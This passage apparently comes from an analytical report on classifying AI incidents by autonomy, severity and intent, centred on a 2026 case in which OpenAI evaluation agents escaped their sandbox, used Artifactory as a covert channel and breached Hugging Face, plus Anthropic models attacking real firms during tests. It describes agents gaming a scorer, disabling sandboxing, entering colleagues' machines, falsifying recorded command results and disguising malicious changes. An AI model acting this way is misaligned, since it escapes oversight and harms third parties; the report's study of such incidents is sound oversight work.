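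How a record became public almost determines whether there was harm. "In the wild" covers real attacks and attempts, and "safety failure" covers failures with no attacker. In a responsible disclosure, somebody reports a flaw to the vendor, usually before anyone has exploited it. A research demonstration shows what could happen. The table gives the number of records with realised harm out of the total in each group.

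| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

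Only 7 of the 83 assistant records (8%) are in the first two rows, where harm is common, compared with 33 of 59 (56%) for fully autonomous systems. These shares are almost the same as the two groups' overall harm rates. Within the first two rows combined, harm occurred in 6 of 7 assistant records, 40 of 52 semi-autonomous ones and 30 of 33 fully autonomous ones, so most of the rise in harm with autonomy disappears. Assistants have a low overall rate largely because researchers publish many flaws in them that nobody is known to have exploited.

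Statisticians call this confounding: a third factor, here the route to publication, is related to both autonomy and harm. One way to adjust for it is direct standardisation, which calculates what each group's harm rate would be if all the groups had the same mix of disclosure types:

*R*<sub>a</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> × *r*<sub>a,c</sub>,

where *w*<sub>c</sub> is the share of disclosure type *c* in the whole population, and *r*<sub>a,c</sub> is the harm rate for autonomy label *a* within that type. Kumar and colleagues report standardised rates of 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the same order of labels. These figures cover the full catalogue of 487 records, which also includes physical systems and events where a person acted on an AI's output. They are therefore not adjusted versions of the 8% to 54%.

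The researchers consider the approval-gated group in the 336 records too small for a precise adjustment, because it has only one record in each of the two rows where harm is common. Applying the formula to the table anyway gives roughly 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%. Two records, the single harmful disclosure and the single harmful demonstration, account for about six percentage points of the last figure.

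Autonomy may still have an effect. The largest remaining difference between sizeable groups is in the first row, where all 17 attacks involving fully autonomous systems caused harm, compared with 24 of 35 involving semi-autonomous ones. Autonomy may be part of the reason, but failed attacks on unsupervised bots may also go unpublished because nobody notices them. Measuring the effect would require comparable systems that differ in autonomy, and the number of runs of each, including runs in which nothing went wrong.

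The labels may also depend partly on the outcome, because a coder looking for the most independent action in an event has more to examine in a damaging failure than in a short demonstration. The second reviewer could see the first coder's labels, so the registry has no independent check on how consistently people apply the labels.

### Proposed levels and measurements

A standard scale could make disclosures easier to compare, but the proposals of 2025 and 2026 rank systems by different properties. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) combines the range of tasks a system can do with how little supervision it has. Its lowest level of autonomy is a system that can carry out a single automated task, and its highest is one that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. The Remoteli bot did one thing, so it would be near the bottom of this scale, but the registry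 gives it the highest label and CSET's definitions would put it at the most autonomous level.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) defines six levels of autonomy. A system at the fourth level, L3, can decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses this scale and assigns L2 to agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files, because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond their competence or when to defer to their owner. An agent that fails to stop and ask therefore ranks lower on this scale, although the same failure would usually make it sound more autonomous in an incident report.

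*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels are based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise intervene. Feng et al. suggest that careful development of agents at this highest level may be justified in a closed environment such as a sandbox. The July intrusion shows that this condition is weak, since OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox.

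This definition makes autonomy a choice by the developer, separate from capability. An excellent agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a calculator that runs in the background all day has high autonomy. The test Feng and colleagues propose does not keep the two fully separate. An evaluator runs the agent alone, then adds human help in stages until the agent reaches a set success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. A more capable agent needs less help, so it would receive a higher level even if its developer had designed it to ask permission.

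*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to assess an agent by inspecting its code without running it. Raters score the agent's possible impact, based on the actions it can take and the environment it can reach. They also score the oversight built into it, including whether it consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never. When three researchers rated ten applications, their agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers could easily publish such settings after an incident, and readers would then know whether an approval step existed. The code would not show whether the person approving had paid attention, or what the agent did once it was running.

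*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) assigns separate levels to what an agent can do and how much autonomy an organisation allows it. The first level informs the second but does not determine it. An incident report also needs to record what the agent actually did. In the Replit case, the agent could delete the database and did so, although the user had forbidden changes. A single autonomy level would not show that the agent exceeded its permission. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most current evaluations don't separate capability from permitted autonomy because they rely on capability benchmarks.

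Autonomy is also different from danger. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people give up more control as a system becomes more autonomous, and that risk grows with autonomy. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million individual actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and, separately, for risk. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

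## Severity of harm and severity of conduct

In its July 20 post on long-running models, OpenAI describes a model that tried to end every process it had permission to end on a machine. The command timed out and did nothing. OpenAI calls the case "low-severity". This could mean that no harm occurred, that little harm would have followed if the command had worked, that the model barely overstepped its permissions, or that nobody needed to respond quickly. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

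Severity of harm is how bad the consequences were, or could have been, for people, property or institutions. Investigators can use evidence such as injuries and losses to establish what harm occurred, but they have to judge what harm could have occurred. Severity of conduct is how far the system's behaviour departed from what it was permitted to do, whatever the consequences. An alert's severity determines how fast staff respond, and a person or a program has to set it before anyone knows the outcome.

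| Event | Harm that occurred | Harm that could have occurred | Conduct | Priority given by staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driving system fails to recognise a pedestrian, who dies (hypothetical) | Very high | Very high | Low: it did an authorised task badly | High |
| The command to end every permitted process | None | Lost work on one machine | Debatable | None: the monitor missed it |
| Agents' control of Artifactory, June 26 to July 4 | An outage inside OpenAI | Very high | High: they took administrator rights | Low on June 27, high on July 5 |

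On June 27, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems, but they advised that the evaluation need not stop. On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and revoked the agents' credentials. Staff had more evidence by then, but they also had a broken service to repair, and the visible harm may have prompted them to look harder.

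### Scales of harm

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, wrote an early set of definitions that several later scales build on. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives five levels:

- negligible: minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied
- minor: limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties
- moderate: injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties
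- severe: a small number of people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption at a regional or national scale
- critical: many people killed, or serious disruption at a national or global scale.

Every level above negligible also covers harm that nearly occurred, so a near miss that could have killed many people gets the same label as an incident that killed many people. A separate field records whether an incident caused harm or was a near miss, but annotators marked it as unclear for 44 of 100 incidents.

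The definitions have no numerical thresholds, so annotators must decide where "a small number" of deaths becomes "many". Two annotators classify each incident independently before peer review. Even so, the ratings don't fully match the definitions. Eight of the 100 incidents involved a death, but only six are rated "severe", and the published counts allow at most one "critical" rating. At least one fatal incident must therefore be rated lower or "unclear". Perhaps the annotators doubted that the AI system had caused the death.

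MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores each type of harm an incident caused separately, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Its scale adds quantifiable criteria to CSET's work. The tracker covers ten types of harm. Five are material: physical harm to people, financial loss, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, differential treatment of groups, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and breaches of privacy.

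*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that assigns these scores by querying a version of Claude twice for each incident. The first query produces a summary and a structured list of reported harms. The second rates the severity of those harms from the list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few differed by much more. Disagreement was more common for qualitative harms, such as damage to democratic norms, than for quantitative ones. Two points is a large error on a five-point scale, and Mylius advises readers to treat patterns in the data as illustrative until further validation.

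Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose four levels for systems such as telecommunications and power networks. They define the levels by example:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Critical | Major nationwide outages, complete system failures |
| High | Significant disruptions, major service degradation |
| Moderate | Regional outages, partial service degradation |
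| Low | Minor interruptions, brief service slowdowns |

Agarwal and Nene's severity examples mix the area affected with the depth and length of the failure, so a five-minute nationwide outage could be critical or low, and a three-day regional one could be moderate or high. Artifactory's crash on July 4 was a complete failure of one system, which suggests "critical", but it only interrupted work inside one company. The examples don't help much with the Hugging Face intrusion either, because they all concern failures of service, even though Agarwal and Nene list data breaches as a type of incident.

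The OECD has only one step in severity, from incident to serious incident, and lets each jurisdiction define "serious". California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage are much easier to check, but almost no incident will reach them.

A severity scale is useful for comparing incidents only if it spreads them across its levels. CSET's annotators rated 46 of the 100 incidents negligible and 19 minor. Among the 83 incidents they rated from negligible to severe, two picked at random would have the same rating 38% of the time. If a scale put 95 of 100 incidents at one level and five at another, two picked at random would have the same rating 90% of the time, so the scale could rarely be used to rank one above the other.

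The distribution also depends on which events reach the database. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the AI Incident Database's autonomous-vehicle incidents with collision reports that companies must file with California. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions, and the two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. Because the database relies on media reports, it under-represents minor events. Suppose there are 100 crashes, two of them fatal, and journalists cover both fatal crashes and eight others. Fatal crashes would make up 2% of all crashes but 20% of those in the database. Average severity in the database could rise simply because journalists covered fewer minor collisions.

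### Combining several scores into one

Ten scores per incident are hard to compare, so a report may reduce them to one. Three simple methods are to take the highest score, add the scores, or count the harm types involved. The five hypothetical incidents below have a score from 1 to 5 for each type of harm that occurred.

| Incident | Scores | Maximum | Sum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fatal fault in a medical device | Physical harm 5 | 5 (1st) | 5 (4th) | 1 (5th) |
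| B: attack on a payment network | Infrastructure 4, financial loss 4, privacy 3 | 4 (2nd) | 11 (1st) | 3 (3rd) |
| C: biased public-service chatbot | Toxic content 2, differential treatment 2, rights 2, democratic norms 1, privacy 1 | 2 (4th) | 8 (2nd) | 5 (1st) |
| D: leak of customer records | Privacy 3, financial loss 3 | 3 (3rd) | 6 (3rd) | 2 (4th) |
| E: agent deletes and exposes a small firm's files | Financial loss 1, property 1, infrastructure 1, privacy 1 | 1 (5th) | 4 (5th) | 4 (2nd) |

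Each method ranks a different incident first. The fatal fault ranks first by maximum but last by count, because it caused only one type of harm.

Adding scores assumes that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm, and that each step up the scale adds the same amount of harm. Mylius explicitly does not claim that levels are equivalent across harm types. The second assumption is also doubtful, because few people would consider five minor inconveniences equal to one catastrophe. If each level were ten times as bad as the one below, with level 1 worth one point, incident A would score 10,000, B 2,100, D 200, C 32 and E 4, which is the same order as ranking the incidents by their highest single score.

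Taking the maximum avoids the assumption of equal steps, but it still treats levels as comparable across harm types and is sensitive to errors. Suppose a language model has a 2% chance of wrongly raising a harmless score to 4 or above, independently for each of the ten types. About 18% of harmless incidents would then have at least one high score. Counting harm types is the crudest of the three methods, and the result depends on how the taxonomy divides them. For example, merging property damage with financial loss would reduce incident E's count from four to three.

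For most purposes, publishing the separate scores is better than publishing any of these totals. If a single figure is needed, the maximum is the easiest to defend, as long as a person checks the score that determines it.

### OpenAI's "low-severity" cases

When OpenAI tested its new monitor in replays, the safeguards caught considerably more of the long-running model's misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI described everything they missed as "low-severity". It then restored limited access. The label was therefore part of its case that the model was safe enough to use again, but the post did not define a severity scale or say who had made the judgement.

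OpenAI gives three examples:

| What the model did | Harm that could have followed | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| It started a second coding session with approval prompts and sandboxing turned off, to reach a project-tracking tool | Anything that session did without checks | Turned off a safeguard unnecessarily |
| It noticed a missing resource, logged in to other machines belonging to its user, and tried to enter machines belonging to other employees | Exposure or disruption of colleagues' work | Tried to enter other people's systems "without a good reason" |
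| Its commands kept hanging, and it tried to end every process it could | Lost work on one machine | Chose a destructive way to clear a fault |

OpenAI reports no harm from any of the three incidents, so "low-severity" fits them all if it refers to harm that occurred. If it refers to potential harm, it still fits the last incident reasonably well, because the command could only have affected one machine and engineers sometimes clear stuck processes in the same drastic way. The label is hardest to accept for the attempt to access colleagues' machines. OpenAI says the model failed to get in but does not say what stopped it. If an access control did, then the control, more than the model's conduct, kept the severity low.

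One way to tell what a severity label measures is to ask whether it would have changed if the attempt had succeeded. If OpenAI would still have called the incident low-severity after the command ran and destroyed a day's work, the scale measures conduct or possible harm. Otherwise it measures outcomes, and a model can receive a lower rating because a command timed out, even though it behaved no better.

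The rest of the post suggests indirectly that OpenAI may be grading conduct, with the defeat of a control near the top of the scale. OpenAI paused access because of incidents like the hour-long escape to post on GitHub and the disguised credential. In both, the model got past a control that had blocked it. In the low-severity cases it didn't, except perhaps when it turned off the sandbox for its second session. Such a scale would be sensible, but it is inferred from five examples.

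OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards" in the several weeks since it restored access. It didn't define "serious", so readers can't tell whether the model got past safeguards in smaller ways during that time, or how often.

A published threshold would also help readers interpret other counts of misconduct. In the simulation that Socket cited, reviewers counted flags of severity three or higher for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the models is useful if the reviewers applied the same standard to both, but the counts mean little to a reader who doesn't know what conduct is rated three.

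### Rising severity at a constant rate

OpenAI's August report uses "severity" to describe a change in unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI staff looked for such communication in the written reasoning from one of the training runs that contributed to the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. They found that its overall rate stayed roughly constant during training while its severity increased.

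The sharp increase OpenAI reports is in "more significant" communication, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share. Severity here depends on what the agents communicated, whether or not it harmed anyone, so it is closest to severity of conduct.

A hypothetical example shows how both trends can occur together. Early in training, 100 of every 10,000 runs contain unauthorised communication, and agents share data in two of them. Late in training, the total is again 100, but agents share data in 20. In the other 80, they still do nothing worse than leave each other notes. The overall rate is 1% at both times, while the rate of data sharing, the more serious kind, rises tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%.

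A company that monitored only the overall rate would have missed this change. But a reader told only that "severity rose sharply" could easily overestimate how common the serious cases were. OpenAI's chart of the more serious kind uses an expanded vertical scale, which makes a small rate easier to see but makes its growth look larger next to the chart of the overall rate. The finding covers one training run, and OpenAI itself defined the line between ordinary and "more significant" communication.

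### Alerts and the promised triggers

Severity means something different again for alerts, because staff have to decide what to do when they know little. A simple way to set the threshold is to compare the expected loss from waiting with the cost of stopping. If *p* is the probability that an alert is genuine, *L* the loss that stopping would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping, staff should stop when

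*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

If pausing a test costs $20,000 and an intrusion would cost $2 million, a pause is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 1% chance of being genuine. Most pauses at that threshold would be unnecessary, so a large number of severe alerts is not evidence that many severe incidents occurred.

OpenAI announced a similar rule in August. Its most severe alerts, such as those for violations of a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under a rule like this, the June 27 responders would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

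In the report, OpenAI also promises a framework of "severity-based escalation triggers", which it was still developing in August. The framework is meant to specify which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond at each level. OpenAI names three kinds of behaviour that it will cover, none of which has to involve harm: attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security controls. Separately, OpenAI plans severity thresholds for misbehaviour during training, with three possible responses: immediate containment, a correction during the run, or a correction before the next run.

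The first two triggers would probably have covered events that OpenAI treated lightly at the time. Responders on June 27 knew that agents were using a message board, which is unauthorised coordination. The long-running model's attempts to enter colleagues' machines could count as attempts to get around a boundary, although OpenAI called them low-severity. These descriptions need not conflict, because a framework can give such attempts a low severity level and require only a brief review.

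When severity levels are defined by the company's response, readers of a disclosure learn whether the company took a specific action, such as pausing the run, whereas "severe" alone could mean almost anything. But a company can lower the level by choosing a milder response, so outsiders would still need to know which behaviour triggers which level.

### A proposal for escalation between countries

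Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, address a decision at the other end of the scale: when an incident needs coordination between countries. Their framework has three outcomes. An incident can lead to escalation, which mobilises an international response, to an alert, which shares information or offers support, or to no action. Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

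1. Was AI a causal factor? If assessors are reasonably confident that it was not, they discard the case.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, including defence.
3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern? If so, assessors add related incidents together and judge them as one.
5. Did harm occur in a recognised category, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on MIT's scale? If so, they escalate.
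6. Does its spread across borders require international coordination? If so, they escalate.
7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries that require coordination? If so, they escalate.
8. Did a near miss or a hazard reveal a danger that existing controls don't adequately address? If so, they issue an alert.

The fifth criterion uses the highest score across harm types, so one harm type at level 4 is enough. Of the hypothetical incidents above, A and B would lead to escalation at this step. Gomez and colleagues chose level 4 as a threshold between the EU's undefined "serious" and California's very high numbers. MIT's tracker uses a language model to assign its scores, and an error of one point could change the result, so a government would need people to assess cases near the threshold.

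Three events trigger immediate escalation, before any harm occurs: expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights, unless the theft is confirmed to be contained; and a developer having no confirmation that it can correct or shut down its system. Gomez and colleagues argue that waiting for harm is unworkable in these cases because the developer sees the danger but usually can't see what happens downstream. For example, a developer may know within hours that a model's weights were stolen but never learn what the thief did with them. Public health offers a precedent, since countries must notify the World Health Organization of any smallpox case, however mild.

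The seventh criterion divides recovery into four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring social conditions such as public trust. For each stage, *D* is the share of the damage that nobody can reverse, from 0 to 1. If responders stop a system from doing further harm but never regain control of it, *D* is near 0 for the first stage and 1 for the second, and the framework also sets it to 1 for the two later stages.

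Assessors rarely know *D* at the start, so they use the worst value consistent with the first reports. Gomez and colleagues illustrate its effect with an estimate of total damage,

*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*<sub>r</sub>,

where *C* here is the cost per affected party, *N* is the number of parties and *C*<sub>r</sub> is the cost of reaching a new normal state. If an incident affects 200 companies at $50,000 each, a first estimate of *D* = 0.5 gives $5 million before *C*<sub>r</sub>. If investigators later lower *D* to 0.05, the figure falls to $500,000. The early estimate would have been ten times too high, but Gomez and colleagues accept such errors because officials can cancel a response more easily than they can undo permanent harm.

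This caution leads to false alarms. Most incidents are uncertain at first, so a worst-case rule could send many of them to international bodies, whose staff might then stop taking the reports seriously. Gomez and colleagues recognise a similar trade-off when it is unclear whether AI was involved. Their short list of immediate triggers limits false alarms from those triggers, but the seventh criterion can apply to far more events.

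They tested the framework on ten documented cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, led to escalation. So did a case in which thousands of users made sexualised images of real people without consent, using the chatbot Grok's image generator, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Few of those images would reach level 4 individually, so judging each one separately would miss the scale of the harm. An exposed database at Moltbook, an agent platform, was a near miss and led only to an alert, although researchers had reached 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes.

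Gomez and colleagues used the Israeli military's reported targeting systems to test an exclusion for military uses and discarded the case on that basis, which is puzzling because the framework proposes no such exclusion. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently, and that putting deaths and damage to democracy on one numerical scale involves value judgements.

The Hugging Face intrusion would be a hard case for the third criterion. OpenAI was able to shut down its agents, as it showed on July 20, but during the attack it didn't know that it needed to. If "confirmed ability" means only the technical means to stop a system, the condition was not met. If it also requires the developer to know what its agents are doing, the intrusion called for immediate escalation from the first day. Even under the first reading, the eighth criterion would likely lead to an alert,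 since other developers also test agents in sandboxes that might fail in similar ways.

Conduct has little direct influence on the outcome apart from loss of control. Gomez and colleagues considered the system's level of autonomy as a separate criterion but rejected it as insufficient by itself. They also rejected the actor's intent, because responders can rarely determine it in the first hours and must contain an outbreak whether or not it was deliberate. An agent that deceived its developer but stayed under control and harmed nobody would probably lead to an alert at most.

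## How wording about intent and permission changes what readers conclude

Calling an agent "rogue", or its attack an accident, is a claim about why the agent acted. Even without such wording, readers who learn that an agent broke into a company's servers may infer that the model can do this (capability), tends to do it (propensity) and was trying to do it (intent), but each conclusion needs its own evidence.

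### From an event to capability, propensity and intent

One well-documented event proves capability only under the conditions in which it happened. OpenAI's agents ran without the usual filters against hacking, and hundreds of them worked together, so the event is not evidence of what one agent could do alone. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached milestones in their projects to trick the test's scorer that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents also cooperated in the intrusion, where one found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another was the first to run commands there.

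OpenAI writes in its technical report that the group of agents "successfully completed its objectives", but does not define "objectives". Wijk and colleagues found that by July 13 the agents had not achieved their main aim, a general way to trick the scorer. Both statements can be true if OpenAI means only the objective of breaking in, but they give opposite impressions of how capable the agents were.

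A single event, however well documented, can show that a model is capable of a behavior, but it gives almost no information about how often the behavior occurs. Establishing propensity takes repeated runs under stated conditions, including the runs in which the behavior did not occur.

Even a high propensity does not establish intent. A faulty program may crash every day without aiming to, and an agent may carry out a deliberate plan only once. A workable definition is that an agent intends an outcome if it acts to bring it about and would have acted differently if it had expected the action to fail. This definition doesn't require the agent to be conscious, and researchers can test for intent in this sense. For example, they could give one group of agents the scorer's source code and withhold it from another. If only the second group attacked Hugging Face, that would be strong evidence that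 the agents attacked it to get information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test on the main model because OpenAI had encrypted it and closed it to researchers.

People also use "intent" to mean knowing that an action is forbidden, or wanting to cause harm. An agent can try to read a private file, knowing that nobody has allowed it, without wanting to harm the file's owner. The developer's intent may also differ from the agent's. Willison calls the July event an "accidental cyberattack", which is right about OpenAI, whose staff did not plan it, but the agents attacked Hugging Face on purpose.

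### What recorded reasoning can establish

An agent's chain of thought is good evidence of what it considered before it acted. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their own actions, or those of other agents, as unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. It is hard to argue that these agents lacked the information to know they shouldn't act this way.

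A few agents acted on such judgements. One refused to join the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access, calling it social engineering, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. The agents were therefore able to hold back for ethical reasons, but they rarely did.

Recorded reasoning is weaker evidence of why an agent acted. The reason it writes down may not be the one that drove the action, and a motive that did affect it may never appear in the text. Staged reasoning is less likely in this case, though still possible, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought and the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read theirs.

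Drawing conclusions from what the reasoning leaves out is even harder. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Other searches found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. But an AI model did the searching, and it judged the transcripts leniently. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

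The two August reports also conflict on whether agents managed to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made the recorded result of a command differ from what really happened, usually as a small test. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Neither report explains the discrepancy. The monitors may use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, or the two teams may mean different things by affecting a log.

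### Competing accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

In OpenAI's account, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI reviewers list the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on July 11. The reviewers found that 97 of the agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 were interested in both. The disagreement is about which motive came first. The reviewers chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels in detail and consider the two motives hard to tell apart.

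The investigators' account is more convincing for July 11. By then the agents could produce valid flags, and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of limited use. OpenAI's description covers the evaluations as a whole and better fits July 8, when agents were asking each other for public material about their tasks.

The right fix depends on which account is correct. If the agents wanted answers, a developer should keep answers out of their reach. If they wanted to understand the scorer, the developer could tell them exactly how scoring works. In July, telling them might have prevented the attack, but only because the agents would have learned that nobody checked how they got their flags, so they would have cheated successfully and OpenAI might not have noticed.

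OpenAI also calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that keep working for a long time, and messages from other agents. Although the combination may well have been rare, its individual parts were not. OpenAI's own table of events goes back to April 20, and the company found in its review that cheating and out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had both increased during training. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's models have solved all but 22% of the tasks. If both figures are right and cover the same tasks, the models have produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that have no intended solution if the true share is 30%, or at least 160 if it is 40%.

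The causes were not independent either. Three unrelated conditions that each hold in 10% of runs coincide in one run in a thousand, but if the same experiment always brings them together, they coincide in one in ten. OpenAI's test combined impossible tasks, a model trained to persist and a shared package store. Its plan of action includes changes at every stage of training, which would be excessive if the causes had coincided by chance rather than as part of a pattern.

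Hugging Face published its first account before anyone had connected the intrusion to a test. It described an "agentic attacker" and guessed that the model was either a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. Both guesses imply a hostile person using an AI tool, so calling the police, as Hugging Face did, was a natural response. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the event as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. Hugging Face also wrote about separating real impact from "decoy activity". The word "decoy" implies an intent to mislead, but with hundreds of agents at work, some of that activity may have been failed or duplicated effort.

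Retellings also changed the number of agents. Hugging Face's July 27 timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* refers to "two of its autonomous agents", apparently confusing agents with models. A reader of either account would not suspect that hundreds of agents were connected by a channel that needed closing.

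News reports often used the word "rogue". Fortune (2026) wrote on July 21 of the risk of models "going rogue", and *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, refers to OpenAI's "rogue models". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the claim to OpenAI, but the statement it quotes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the event "a significant security incident". "Rogue" suggests a system that has abandoned its task for aims of its own. But the agents ignored their limits in order to pass the test that OpenAI had set. Some also sacrificed their own tasks because other agents asked them to, which was not part of OpenAI's instructions, but this too served the aim of passing the test.

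| Wording | Cause it suggests | Remedy it suggests | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for solutions | Answers were within reach | Protect the answers | Partial; probably not the main motive on July 11 |
| Wanted to understand the scorer | Impossible tasks and a false belief about scoring | Fix the tasks and explain the scoring | Better, but based on unchecked AI labels |
| "Outlier scenario" | A rare coincidence | Prevent the combination | Poor for the separate causes |
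| "Agentic attacker" | A hostile person with an AI tool | Police and stronger defences | Poor; OpenAI was running a test |
| "Rogue" | A model with aims of its own | Retrain or retire the model | Partial |
| "Escaped" | A barrier that failed | Build better barriers | Good |
| "Accidental" | Human error | Better procedures | Good for OpenAI's staff, poor for the agents |

The accounts are also not fully independent of each other. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's longer account. The investigators' work also informed OpenAI's own report.

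### Anthropic's disclosure of July 30

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six used tests from Irregular, an outside partner. The tests had live internet access by mistake, although Anthropic's prompt described a closed simulation.

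"Unauthorised access" can mean that the owner had not given permission, that an agent got past a barrier, or that it knowingly broke a rule. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases differ on these points.

| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's models at three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's permission | None | None |
| Developer's instructions | Use one specified weakness in an assigned target | Find the flag, with no limits on where to look |
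| Barrier around the test | Present, and defeated | Missing by mistake |
| Knowing violation | Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope | Depends on the model |

Fortune (2026) reported on July 31 that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude models "broke out" of the test environment, but Anthropic had written that the models used "an open path". This distinction applies only to the test environment. The models also got past the organisations' own barriers, such as passwords, although Anthropic describes the techniques as basic.

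The hardest part to judge is whether the three models knowingly broke a rule, and they differed on this. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

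Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Early in the run it wrote that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems, and Mythos 5 never reconsidered. If its stated belief was sincere, this was not a knowing violation, though a person who saw the risk and then talked himself out of it would still be called reckless.

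The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The disclosure supports this well for the research model but poorly for Opus 4.7. Anthropic also says that models which recognised a system as real and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. Its description supports that explanation for only two of the four runs and gives no reason for the other two. Even for Mythos 5, Anthropic concedes that the model's conduct fell short and plans more training, which would be unnecessary if the network settings were the only problem.

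The pattern across models is weak evidence of improvement, as Anthropic cautions. In five runs, the model concluded that a target was real and held to that conclusion. It stopped in one of the five, which was the newest model's only run. If the stop had been equally likely to occur in any of the five, there would have been a one in five chance of it occurring in that run.

### Who relies on the distinctions

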